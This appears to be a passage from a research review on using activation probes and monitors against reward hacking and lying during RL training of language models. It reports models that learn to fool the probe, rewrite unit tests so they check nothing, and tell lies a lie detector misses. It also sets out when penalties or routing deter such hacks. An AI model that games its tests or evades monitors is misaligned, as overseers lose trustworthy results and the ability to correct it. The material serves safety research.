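Fel and colleagues found further support for frozen copies when they trained models to give fewer harmful answers. A fixed direction read from a frozen copy led to less harm at the same level of usefulness than probes they kept updating during training. It also left the trained model easier to monitor. Refitting a probe had helped in the earlier experiments that passed gradients through it, so whether refitting helps seems to depend on how the probe is used in training.

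### When the probe is the whole reward

A very accurate probe can still be a very poor reward. In the Stanford student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game much like the one in the GRAFT experiments. A probe for correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.982. They then used the probe's score as the reward in place of the exact check of the answer.

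When training started from a model that had already trained on the exact check, accuracy fell from 57% to 32% while the probe's score approached 1. When it started from an earlier version, accuracy fell from 29% to 7%. The probe had learned to associate correct answers with methodical-sounding reasoning. In the second run, every output contained at least three of seven signs of that style, and the style no longer indicated whether the arithmetic was right. Only 15% of outputs from a model trained on the exact check contained that many signs.

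The probe read a reference copy of the model, but Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded that copy from the latest version each round. A permanently frozen copy might have behaved differently, though probably not very differently, because the exploit was visible in the text.

They also tried multiplying the probe's score by the exact check. A wrong answer could then receive a reward of at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% with the check alone, a difference too small to be reliable. This protection depends on the check being exact. In a reward hacking environment, the model exploits the check, so a successful hack would pass it and receive the probe's score as its reward.

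Their proposed safe use is as a baseline:

advantage = own reward − average probe score of the group's other answers

An answer's own probe score never enters its advantage, so training doesn't reward an answer for fooling the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy derived this but didn't test it experimentally. The method is safe because the probe doesn't affect which behaviour training favours, but for the same reason it can't discourage hacking.

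In another run, the model learned only from the four outputs in each group of eight that the probe scored highest, which resembles screening. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy barely changed, but the average number of answers per output halved, from 1.83 to 0.91. So using a probe only to select outputs can still shift the model's style toward what the probe scores highly.

### How good does a lie detector have to be?

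Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, looked for the conditions under which training with a probe produces honesty. They used 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and one that contradicts information the model was given. A truthful reply earned 1, a lie that the probe missed earned 2, and a lie that it caught earned −1. If the probe catches a share r of lies, the average lie earns

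2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

Telling the truth therefore earns a higher average reward than lying once the probe catches more than a third of lies, but the probe had to catch far more than that to prevent most lying. With a probe that caught 57% of lies, the average lie earned a reward of about 0.3, but the model trained with GRPO lied in 93% of its responses because it had found lies that the probe missed. With a probe that caught 95%, 8% of responses were lies.

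This was semantic evasion, since the probe only helped label a fixed set of replies and was never run on the model during training. Many of the undetected lies still scored higher than truthful replies, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

A stronger KL term also helped. In the ideal case, a KL term of weight β lets training multiply the odds of one reply over another by

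exp(difference in reward / β)

A missed lie earns 1 more reward than the truth, so with a KL weight of β = 0.1, training can multiply the odds of such a lie by about 22,000. At β = 0.05, the factor is nearly 500 million, and the KL term hardly restrains lying. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of frontier models would accept such a strong KL term. A strong KL term also helps only if the starting model is honest, as theirs was.

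The training algorithm also affected how often models lied. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of reply pairs, so the model doesn't generate its own replies during training and can't learn from them which lies go undetected. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of responses at realistic catch rates.

Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* gives similar evidence. They had a 1-billion-parameter model write five replies to each toxic comment, then used DPO to train it to prefer the reply with the lowest toxicity-probe score over the one with the highest. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe kept an AUC of 0.977. When they added the probe's score to the loss in ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text, toxicity was 35% instead of 38%, and the probe's AUC was 0.942 instead of 0.974. Each figure comes from one seed and 100 test prompts,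 so the three-point difference means little. The DPO replies were generated by the original model before training began, which had the same effect as having the probe read a frozen copy.

### Honest work has to pay

A penalty can only push the model towards honest work if honest work earns some reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this with two small models and the same coding rewards that Wong and colleagues used. Both models first tried to rewrite the tests, but their own code couldn't pass the new ones. They then returned to honest attempts for about 15 updates. When few of those attempts succeeded, the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that they checked nothing.

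Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking. With easier problems and no limit, one of the two models never returned to it.

Their remedy is a penalty based on a "shortcut" direction in the activations, which they calculated from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. If z is positive, the reward R becomes

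R (1 − ασ(z))

where α sets the strength and σ is the function from the probe formula. (Wu and Tang describe taking the score at the end of the prompt, where all answers in a group would score the same. The method only makes sense if the score comes from the answer.)

With α = 1, a successful hack with z = 1 still gets a reward of about 0.9, more than a wrong answer, so hacking remains worthwhile. With α = 2, the same hack gets about −1.6. Accordingly, raising α from 1 to 2 reduced hacking from 84% to 24.9% in one model (compared with 99.9% without a penalty) and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. With α = 2, the first model also solved 12.0% of problems honestly, compared with 1.2% without the penalty and 15.2% when hacking was impossible throughout training.

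At α = 2, an answer that scores even slightly above its group's average loses its whole reward, so in a group without hacks about half of the honest solutions could get no reward. Yet when hacking was impossible, the penalty lowered the solve rate only from 15.2% to 15.0%. False alarms seem to do little damage when they follow no pattern that the model can learn. A relative score has a drawback when every answer is a hack, because the half with below-average scores keep their full reward, which favours hacks that look less like shortcuts.

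Wu and Tang also report that the shortcut direction barely moved during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. They measured this in models trained without the penalty, so the result doesn't show that the direction would stay stable under the penalty.

### Choosing between a penalty and routing

The earlier calculation of when hacking pays generalizes to a simple condition. Suppose a successful hack earns H and an honest attempt earns a on average. The monitor flags a share f of honest attempts and catches a share r of one kind of hack. A penalty of size λ makes that kind of hack a losing strategy if

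λ(r − f) > H − a

With the rewards from the coding environment, a penalty of 3.0 and a false positive rate of 10%, the monitor has to catch at least this share:

| Problems the model solves honestly | Average honest reward before penalties | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 90% |
| 35% | 1.55 | 75% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 60% |
| 70% | 2.6 | 40% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 20% |

A penalty can work with a mediocre probe when the model can already do most of the work honestly, but may fail even with a good probe when it can't. The probe has to catch a large enough share of every kind of hack, including the kind it catches least often. Cundy and Gleave's experiment showed that a high enough average catch rate isn't sufficient.

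A developer should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each known kind of hack. If the misses are spread evenly across kinds, a penalty is simpler and avoids the drawbacks of ablation. For example, the detector in *HACKTRACE* had been exposed to many kinds of shortcut, and strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5% while the detector stayed accurate. If the monitor catches some kind of hack no more often than it flags honest work, no penalty is large enough to deter that kind. Routing is then the better choice, provided the monitor catches enough of the hacks that training favours and the hacks it misses resemble the ones it catches.

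If the model rarely succeeds honestly and the monitor is also poor, neither method is promising. Easier problems would help both, because honest work would earn more reward under a penalty and the retain adapter would have more honest answers to train on.

A penalty also requires a check that is kept out of training, but the check can be simple. If a model hacks on 26% of outputs, as the penalized model in the number game did, someone who can recognize the hack and reads 20 random outputs has only about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing no hacks. At a hacking rate of 1.6%, that chance rises to 72%, so detecting rare hacks requires a larger sample or an automatic monitor. If the developer has only one monitor and nobody can judge the outputs, using that monitor for the penalty leaves no separate way to detect hacking.

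### Using both

Ward and colleagues point out that a developer with several monitors can penalize on some and route on others, though they haven't tested this. A natural division is to penalize on a monitor that catches one kind of hack almost perfectly, such as a rule that detects edits to a protected file, and route on a probe that catches more kinds, but less reliably.

GRAFT's routing creates a problem when the penalty monitor and the routing monitor flag the same output. The penalty gives that output a negative advantage, which should discourage the hack. But routing blocks the update to the retain adapter and doubles it in the forget adapter. The parameters the developer keeps would therefore learn nothing from the penalty, while the forget adapter would learn to avoid the behaviour it is supposed to absorb. Penalized outputs should update both adapters, even if the routing monitor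 flags them too.

Penalizing an easily detected hack can also weaken routing's protection, because using that hack keeps the full model from exploring others. Penalizing trivial tests in the number game would probably lead the model to remove checks instead, as the penalized models did. If it did so in 26% of outputs and the routing probe caught half of them, the missed hacks would make up 13% of all outputs and would update the retain adapter. The probe's catch rate on removed checks would then matter more than its average catch rate.

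A developer with only one monitor can mix the methods by penalizing flagged anchor outputs, as in the toy runs, and can adjust the share of outputs treated this way. If the developer instead penalized the most confident flags and routed the uncertain ones, training would again favour hacks with lower probe scores, because a hack just below the penalty threshold would keep its full reward while one just above it would lose some.
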